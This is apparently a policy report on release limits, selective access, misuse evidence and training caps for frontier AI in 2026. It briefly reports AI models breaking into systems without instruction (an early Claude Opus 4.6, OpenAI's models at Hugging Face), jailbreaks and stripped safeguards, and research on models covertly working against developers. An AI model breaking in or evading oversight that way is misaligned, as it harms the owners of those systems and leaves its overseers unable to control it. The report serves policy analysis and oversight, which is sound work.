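A ban in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from releasing models, and it cannot recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Epoch Brief* put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. If American companies stopped releasing better models and open-weight developers kept up their pace, then in about four months customers could download a model as good as any the Americans were selling. The open-weight developers would probably take longer, because they would have no new American models to distill.

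Foreign developers would be catching up only with released models. The American companies' unreleased models could still be far ahead, and the companies might even be extending their lead. A government that judged its position by public rankings would then think it was behind when it was ahead. If foreign developers also kept their best models private, it could make the opposite mistake.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June order immediately helped foreign competitors. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese lab promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defense contractor, also advised customers abroad to control their own AI by using open-weight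 models.

These announcements show that competitors saw a chance to win customers, but not that the order improved their models. Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly finished before 12 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the order, and price was probably a major reason for it. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, so their choices are a poor guide to what large companies with long contracts will do.

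Their stronger argument is about trust. A foreign business that lost access to a model without warning has reason to prefer one it can run on its own hardware, even after the US government lifts the ban. This loss of trust could outlast the ban by years. It would reduce American companies' income, and eventually the training they can fund, without reducing foreign developers' ability to train their own models.

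### Zuckerberg's case against delays, and its limits

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known argument against delaying American releases in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He argues that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, because competitors absorb each other's innovations within months and customers always want the most advanced model. He concludes that any policy that slows American releases, even by a month, "could add significant risk to American leadership" while foreign models advance rapidly.

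He makes an exception when American companies are more than a few months ahead, writing that taking longer over new risks may then lead to safer solutions. He prefers that companies give the government early versions of a model during training, so that officials can protect critical systems without delaying the release.

Zuckerberg's claim about customers is plausible. People switch to better models, and a company that releases a month late may lose business permanently. His claim about leadership is weaker, because a release delay does not stop training. If competitors absorb innovations within months, an early release also helps them catch up. Zuckerberg accepts such copying. He defends distillation under the principle that developers may learn from anything they can observe, which he considers essential to American open-source AI. But a country that wants to protect a two-month lead has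 to be more concerned about copying than he is.

Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. In September he said Meta had held back its own Muse for months, but he rejected an industry-wide slowdown, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). At least in that case, he thought a delay longer than a month was justified.

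The AI Futures Project had published an answer to this kind of argument five days before the essay appeared. It argues that slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse models and algorithms to steal. The essay *America First* raises a related question about the common claim that the United States cannot slow down without a treaty because China would overtake it. That claim is much harder to defend if Chinese progress depends on American advances, as some of the same people say it does.

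This reply works better for a limit on development than for a limit on release. A release ban makes distillation harder, but rivals can still steal the finished model and its methods, so the ban brings only part of the benefit that the AI Futures Project describes.

A release ban may also give up an advantage in applying AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that otherwise sees little conflict between safety and competition, describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's and getting ahead in applications like robots and drones. China could win with weaker models if America's smarter ones only answered questions in a data center. A ban that kept those smarter models from American businesses would make this strategy more likely to work, while AI companies kept developing stronger ones in private.

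## What outsiders lose, and what selective access gives back

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). When a company pauses release but keeps developing, outsiders lose first-hand knowledge of what AI can do, and they can't study the new models' faults or use the models for defence and safety research. Power also stays with the company and perhaps a few officials. Selective access can make up for part of these losses, and evaluators with enough access can find faults that the public never could.

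### Knowing what AI can do

When a company releases a model, many people try it on work they understand. An accountant can soon see whether it can do tax returns without having to trust the developer's tests. A legislator's staff can check an alarming claim about the model in an afternoon. *Beware delaying public deployment* presents full release as a valuable way to discover a model's true capabilities and make society aware of them.

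A company can also describe a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with its long system card for Mythos. But outsiders then learn only what the company measured and chose to publish. Because Anthropic announced its pause, the British MP David Reed knew to ask whether the foreign secretary had discussed it with American counterparts. The minister Chris Elmore replied three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the government was monitoring frontier models closely, but he did not say whether anyone had raised the pause.

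Outsiders also misjudge the timing of progress if they watch only product launches. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts METR obtained at Anthropic was the date when most employees could first use each model.

In the AI 2027 scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research rapidly accelerate. The public uses models that are months behind, which helps explain why nobody acts effectively. The story is fiction, but politicians do tend to neglect problems their voters haven't noticed.

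### Finding a model's faults

Researchers can test a public model without the developer's permission, publish what they find and repeat each other's tests. Wide use also helps reveal rare faults. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards within three days of it going on sale.

But customers see only a model's output, not its checkpoints, its training data or the records of what it did for the company's staff. Its safeguards also block some of the most informative tests. An ordinary customer could not have run the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise with Mythos 5, because it was done with the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, according to Anthropic.

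Preparing for an outside review can also reveal faults. Anthropic acknowledges that it found the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 while its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The model's public release had not revealed the break-in, because the evidence was in the company's own files.

### Using the model for defence and research

A hospital's security staff could use a strong public model to look for weaknesses in the hospital's systems, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program could do the same for that program. Neither is likely to be among the partners a company selects for access. Safety researchers could use the model to automate experiments, or study the model itself. If its release is long delayed, outside researchers have to work on older models, and their results may not hold for the newer ones that matter most.

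Attackers would get the public model too (see "What release limits do prevent"). Whether release helps defenders overall depends partly on how quickly they can act. A large software company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment.

### Who holds the power

Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company that automates AI research extends its lead and becomes better able to extend it further. They expect that companies may cut back external deployment to protect this advantage, and that some systems may only ever be used internally.

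Stix and colleagues' main worry about power is that it could accumulate undetected. Competitors, regulators and voters usually react to something visible, such as a product that takes over a market. A company that gained its advantage from an unreleased model would give them much less warning. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally, so this is a warning about incentives and not a finding about any company.

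Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made a related case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would increase the risk of losing control of such a system, because only a small group could check the plan for keeping it safe. He said secrecy would also make it easier for that group to take power, since nobody else would have comparable AI or know that the group had it.

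People can share the worry about power without expecting superintelligence. In a September 2026 essay in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti ridicules much of the AI safety movement, including AI 2027. He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research, which is broader than a limit on release, would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of both an understanding of AI and the means to defend against its harmful uses. The AI Futures Project, which Petti criticises, makes much the same complaint about delayed release.

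Release spreads power less than either side suggests, though, because customers only rent the model, while the company keeps the weights and has far more chips to run copies on. Release makes the company's advantage smaller and easier to see, but doesn't eliminate it.

### How a delay ends in a jump

If a company releases every model three months late, the public still gets the same series of models, and each improvement is the same size. The public sees a larger jump when the company skips several releases and then resumes.

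At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models gain about 7.4 points on its capability index every three months. If the company normally released a model every quarter but withheld three in a row, the next release would give the public a year of progress, about 29.5 points, at once.

When models are released in smaller steps, software companies can fix the flaws that one generation finds before the next arrives. Schools and employers can change their rules, and governments can learn from failures while the models are still fairly weak. After a long delay, they all have to adapt to several generations at once. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such jumps make delay a fragile strategy. The AI company might not control when the delay ends, since a thief could publish the weights or a foreign competitor could release an equally strong model.

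This objection assumes that society does little with the extra time. If defenders could use the model during the delay and fix most of the flaws it finds, a later release could be safer than an early one despite the jump. Whether the delay improves safety therefore depends largely on who has access in the meantime.

### Which losses selective access repairs

*Beware delaying public deployment* guesses in a footnote that a limited external deployment, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public one, though selected safety researchers, policymakers and businesses could provide some of them. That guess seems right about public awareness and the spread of power, but too pessimistic about the study of faults. The three main kinds of selective access also do quite different things.

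| Kind of access | Public and political awareness | Study of faults | Defence and safety research | Spread of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Mostly among partners | Some, through partners' use | Strong for partners' software; little for other research | Slight, to other selected organisations |
| US government early access | Among a few officials | Government tests, partly classified | Time to protect important systems | Only to officials |
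| Embedded evaluators | Published conclusions, with some of the evidence | Strong, and can cover training and internal use | Some help for safety research; none directly for defenders | Outside scrutiny, but no wider use |

### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Anthropic chose the technology companies that joined Project Glasswing in April, but since the June export controls the government has also had some say over who gets access. The partners' version of the model has lighter safeguards, which is useful to security teams because finding out whether a flaw is dangerous can require the model to write an attack it would otherwise refuse to write.

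A partner can use the model to search its own code for flaws. An engineer then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test it. Users are safer only once they install the update, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of protection. AI speeds up the search more than the later steps, and a long list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Selective access can still benefit many people who don't have it. If a partner uses Mythos to repair a common web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But an organisation outside the programme that writes its own software gets no such help, and neither does a foreign company that Washington has not approved.

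Supporters of selective access can reply to the AI Futures post that defenders need a wide gap between internal and public models. If security teams always have a much better model than the public does, they can fix flaws before attackers find them. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this may be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, and perhaps in the long term. It objects that the strategy would be very expensive and would require discipline, because one large public release could let attackers catch up with defenders overnight.

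Defenders' head start also runs out without any release, because attackers can download open-weight models, which were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. A programme like Glasswing therefore probably has months, not years, to get fixes onto people's computers. Preserving that head start is a good reason to delay release briefly, but a much weaker reason to delay it indefinitely.

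Selective access suits cybersecurity better than biology. The AI Futures post suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology, but that refusing dangerous requests there harms defenders less. A company worried about bioweapons might therefore do better with strict refusals in a public model than with a private programme for biologists.

### Early access for governments

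Under the American voluntary framework, officials can learn what a model can do as early as 30 days before its release and start protecting important systems. The government's benchmarks are classified, so officials may be unable to tell the public much about what they find.

The timing is a bigger weakness. The 30-day window is counted back from release, not from first internal use, so it never opens if a company doesn't plan to release the model. For the Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, the window would have opened on 10 May, when staff had been using Mythos for almost 11 weeks.

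Britain's institute also tests the most capable models before deployment, but it published what it saw in the Mythos 5 exercise, so the public learned more from its access than it can from a classified test.

Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency", in which a company would describe a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before using it internally. In return, the government might help the company with energy supplies and security.

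This would leave fewer people uninformed, but it could also suit a government that wanted the model for its own use. In AI 2027, senior officials know about the takeoff and it still goes badly. Early access for the executive branch does little to limit concentrated power unless legislators, courts or the press can also learn what the executive knows.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team this access (*An update on independent evaluators*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied the six-member team with equipment and office space but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

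Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This improves on the terms of METR's earlier review of misalignment risk, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to assess frontier models and hold no equity in the company. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

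*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

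Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI gives each assessor what it thinks a particular study needs. An employee can follow an unexpected clue into another part of the company, while an assessor with a fixed list of files may have to ask first. This difference matters most for problems that nobody anticipated when the list was made.

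Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not what.

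So far these arrangements are mostly voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of American AI law. A legal requirement would help most with companies that have something to hide, since they are the least likely to invite evaluators in.

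### What METR could tell the public

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test yet of how much an evaluator with privileged access can tell the public. The public learned from it that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's own progress. No product release could have shown this, because customers who test a finished model can't see how the company's researchers made it.

Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

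METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the redactions more harmful. A summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, but readers have only one team's judgement of an ambiguous record. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that readers must rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

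Even METR's access had limits. According to Brinsa, the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It had tested internal models for an earlier project, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let it read the models' written reasoning. For that project, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

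METR's other reviews suggest it can publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. Jurkovic and colleagues published their October review without redactions, but they had seen only one internal document. In November, METR had seen far more but could show readers a much smaller share of it. Deeper access seems to make an evaluator's verdict better informed but harder for others to check.

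In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a verdict alone is not enough. In Cotra's view, published evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work and brings in scientists who gain less from moving fast. It also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, so a company can't easily get away with hiring a friendly one. The November assessment fell much further short of this standard of transparency than METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, which Cotra thought came fairly close because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could.

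Anthropic justified the redactions on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers, but that does not rule out showing them to people who would keep them secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full assessment on 27 November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

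Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, a committee of elected politicians will be able to check METR's reasoning, though the public would still have to rely on the committee's account of what it had read.

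## What release limits do prevent

If only a company's staff and a few vetted partners can use a model, a stranger can't use it to break into a hospital's network or make a virus more dangerous. This is the strongest argument for limiting release, and it doesn't depend on a theory of how AI will develop. The evidence from 2026 supports it best in cybersecurity, where a delay can give defenders a few months. The argument is much stronger against publishing a model's weights than against offering a hosted service, which the company can correct or switch off.

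### The case for holding a model back

A company with millions of customers can't tell in advance which of them are dangerous, so it relies on safeguards, which sometimes fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Claude Fable 5. A release limit works even if the safeguards are bad, because the attacker never gets to try them.

Releasing a dangerous model can also do far more harm than delaying a safe one. A delay deprives customers of a few months' use, but if a company releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, it can't undo the deaths. A government could therefore reasonably prefer delay even if it thought an attack unlikely.

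Delay also gives defenders time, as Project Glasswing did, and makes it harder for others to copy the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help its user reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over, so a well-guarded public model can lead to an unguarded copy elsewhere. Anthropic has seen no such attempts against its Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

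### How people have misused released models

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it evaded them. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

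The misuse also seems to be getting more serious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year for malicious hacking. It scored each account on the threat the user posed, the help the model gave and the possible damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

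All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with Mythos, which it had withheld from the public, or with Fable, which the public could use for about two months of the period. The Mythos finding fits the case for release limits, but Fable's safeguards may have protected people about as well as withholding it would have. The comparison is weak because Anthropic can report only what it detects, and *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the report gives no overall figures for misuse.

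The cases also show that a release limit on the strongest model would not prevent a lot of harm, because these hackers used models that hardly anyone proposed to withhold.

Nobody can yet name a catastrophe that a release limit would have stopped. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major terrorist attack using AI as still to come. The lack of a catastrophe so far could mean that the precautions have worked or that the danger has been small.

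### How much time a delay buys in cybersecurity

Open-weight models limit how long a delay can protect anyone. If a company delays release by *D* months and an open-weight model catches up after *L* months, then

protected time = the smaller of *D* and *L*

If *L* is six months, a three-month delay gives defenders three months and a two-year delay gives them six.

Two recent estimates of the lag are close to that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models in mid-2026 hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The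 two studies used different tests, so Barry's higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos, can build a complete cyberattack without human help. According to the paper, withholding Mythos gave defenders roughly five months. But the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos less closely. If Barry counts back from August, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of about February, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

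The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that those months mattered much. He argued in the autumn that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. He thought attacks would have increased sooner, but without a sudden change in risk. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead.

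Lambert's comparison has a weakness, because the delay may have caused some of the calm he observed. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had been using Mythos for almost five months and, by Anthropic's count, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Attackers in September therefore probably faced better-protected software than they would have in April.

Publishing a security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

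The model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news item about the experiment. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

Only part of a delay is therefore useful. If defenders spend five months finding flaws and users then wait weeks for the updates, attackers with an open-weight model can use the published fixes to find those flaws before the updates arrive. A government that delays a release for cybersecurity reasons should also press software makers to deliver fixes faster.

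### Why biology is different

Defence is much slower in biology. A new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and people can fall ill in the meantime. Delaying a release by a few months therefore does little to prepare a country for an engineered virus. The limit would have to last for as long as defences stay weak, which could be years.

That would be a very long time to withhold a general-purpose model when most of its users have no interest in viruses. The company could instead release the model and have it refuse dangerous requests. As *Beware delaying public deployment* argues, refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, since few doctors need help making a virus spread more easily.

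Anthropic's report describes five biological cases that test this idea, and refusals worked fairly well in two of them. In May, a safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Another researcher, planning bird flu experiments, could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, and most of that help was clerical.

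In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, so the classifier let it through, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved toxins that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it hardly interfered with these experts. The company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

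Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer frontier biological capabilities only to trusted users. This is a good argument for limiting those capabilities to selected users, but a weaker one for withholding the whole model, because a company can verify biologists and let everyone else use the model for other work.

A restriction by one company can also lead users to switch to another company's model. In the chikungunya case, the researchers used a reseller's platform that its developer had set up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Open-weight models give users another way to avoid a restriction. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison.

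### Published weights cannot be recalled

The case for a release limit is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. AISI explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count doesn't measure how capable those models were.

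Hosted models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google can fix Gemini for all its users at once, while Z.ai can't fix the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This short release limit doesn't seem to have achieved much. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. A longer delay might have given defenders more time to prepare,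 but it would not have made the safeguards permanent.

Many objections to release limits are weaker for a rule that covers only weights. The developer can still sell a hosted version, so the public can see what the model does, businesses can use it, and the company keeps its income. But the rule would hinder some safety research, which requires the weights, and prevent organisations from running the model without sending data to its maker. Hugging Face, for example, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. A national rule would also not affect weights published abroad.

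### Correcting a hosted model after release

A company that hosts its model can release it and still limit the damage if something goes wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of how. They list five kinds of correction:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- capping the number of requests, users or applications
- restricting capabilities, for example by filtering outputs or preventing customers from retraining the model
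- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down.

A company can combine these. It might cap requests for everyone except a hospital, or turn off a dangerous feature for everyone except approved testers. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to decide in advance what would trigger each correction, who would order it and what customers would use instead. A year later, Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked such detailed plans.

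If Anthropic had already had a list of verified users before the June order against it, the company might have kept the service running for some of them instead of shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable returned with a new classifier, which was a much narrower correction than a shutdown.

Corrections also fail in ways that a release limit doesn't. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, and the operator was back within days. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A ban also can't disable what someone has already built. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not affect it.

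Shutting a model down also gets harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before customers had built much on either. Suddenly shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries. A company can reduce this problem by capping the number of users at first and raising the cap gradually, which also lets outsiders see the model sooner than a ban would.

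Corrections therefore work best against misuse that builds up over many requests, such as fraud or a long hacking campaign. They are a poor defence when a single answer can give someone the missing step in making a weapon. In that case, a release limit or strict control of that one capability makes more sense.

### Whether the law should cover only use

Some opponents of AI regulation would leave both training and release alone and punish harmful use. Perault (2025) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in light rules for the startups it funds. Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but has no special regime for making hammers. Perault adds that rules on development would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, and that laws against fraud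 and discrimination already apply when the offender uses AI.

This is a sensible approach to ordinary crimes by people the police can reach. It would do less to stop many of the people in Anthropic's report, who worked from Russia, China, Iran and Yemen. Prison also does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack, and prosecuting an attacker can't stop an epidemic that has already started.

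The hammer comparison also assumes a person decides to do the harm, but no customer told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. When a company has a model train its successor, it is also using the model, so Perault's argument, like Howard's, gives no reason to exempt internal use.

### Whether a release limit leads to stronger limits

A release limit might be worth having even if it does little by itself, because it could make stronger rules easier to pass. To enforce the limit, a government needs people who can test models and the legal power to stop a company. It could later use both to restrict internal deployment or training. Politicians may also find it easier to start with products that voters know. *Beware delaying public deployment* says this is very possible, depending on the circumstances.

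The events of 2026 loosely fit this hope. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, and by the end of November Amodei was proposing a waiting period before companies could use new models to improve later ones. But the Hugging Face breach and METR's findings about the pace of research came between those two events and could explain the proposal just as well.

A visible but partial measure could instead reduce support for further action. Voters who hear that the government has banned a dangerous model may assume that it has dealt with the problem and lose interest. Companies can then cite the ban as proof that further rules are unnecessary. A release limit may be especially prone to this because much public concern is about what released products do, such as replacing workers or making deepfakes. If those products stop improving, the concern may fade while unreleased models get stronger.

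Both this danger and the hope that one limit will lead to the next are conjecture. Legislators could guard against the danger by writing the next step into the same law. For example, a release limit could expire after six months unless the government had also set rules for internal use. Supporters would then have to say openly that the release limit was only a first step.

The table shows how a deployment-only restriction would likely affect each threat, assuming the company keeps training its models and using them internally.

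| Threat | Likely effect | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders over weeks or months | Helps, most of all if the model's safeguards are weak or the developer would have published the weights | Fairly sure of the direction; unsure how many attacks it prevents |
| Misuse by outsiders over years | May help or harm: open-weight models catch up, and a late release can bring a sudden jump | Very unsure |
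| Theft of the weights | Little effect: fewer copies to guard, but more reason for a foreign government to steal one | Fairly unsure |
| Misuse by insiders | Does nothing to prevent it; may harm by prolonging the time when only insiders have the model | Sure of the first part; moderately sure of the second |
| Misalignment | Keeps a misaligned model away from customers but does nothing about its work inside the company; may harm if fewer outsiders can study it | Fairly sure about the lack of protection inside; unsure about the added harm |
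| Concentration of power | May harm, because the company's advantage grows and fewer people can see it | Moderately sure of the direction; unsure of the size |

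## Limits on training

A training limit, unlike a release limit, stops or slows a company before it has made the weights, and nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that does not exist. By early December 2026 no government had imposed a training limit, but OpenAI had twice paused its own training and Anthropic had postponed its next large run. A training limit is hard to write into law, mainly because the regulator has to decide which runs to stop before anyone knows what the finished models will be able to do.

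### From choosing a measure to stopping a run

A regulator needs a measure it can apply before a training run starts, usually training compute. The regulator sets a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and requires companies to report any run they expect to exceed it. Inspectors check these reports against evidence such as chip purchases, electricity use and the data center's own logs. If a run exceeds the threshold, the regulator can demand safety tests, attach conditions or order the company to stop.

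A compute threshold triggers duties, such as notifying the regulator or assessing risks, but the company may still train the model. A cap forbids the training run, either outright or until the company meets some condition. The levels in EU and Californian law are thresholds (see "What emergency orders and laws restricted in 2025 and 2026" for the duties). Setting a threshold somewhat too low does little harm because the developer of a harmless model only has extra paperwork, whereas a cap at the same level would end the project.

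OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed conditional caps that companies would adopt voluntarily. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would accept "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

California came close to regulating training directly with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July breach.

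### Why laws count operations

A company can estimate the training compute of a planned run from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The company has to reserve the chips well in advance, so it knows the rough total before it starts.

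An inspector can also check the total using the model's size and the amount of text it processes. Pre-training a standard model takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights that processes 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations. If the two estimates are far apart, the inspector has reason to investigate.

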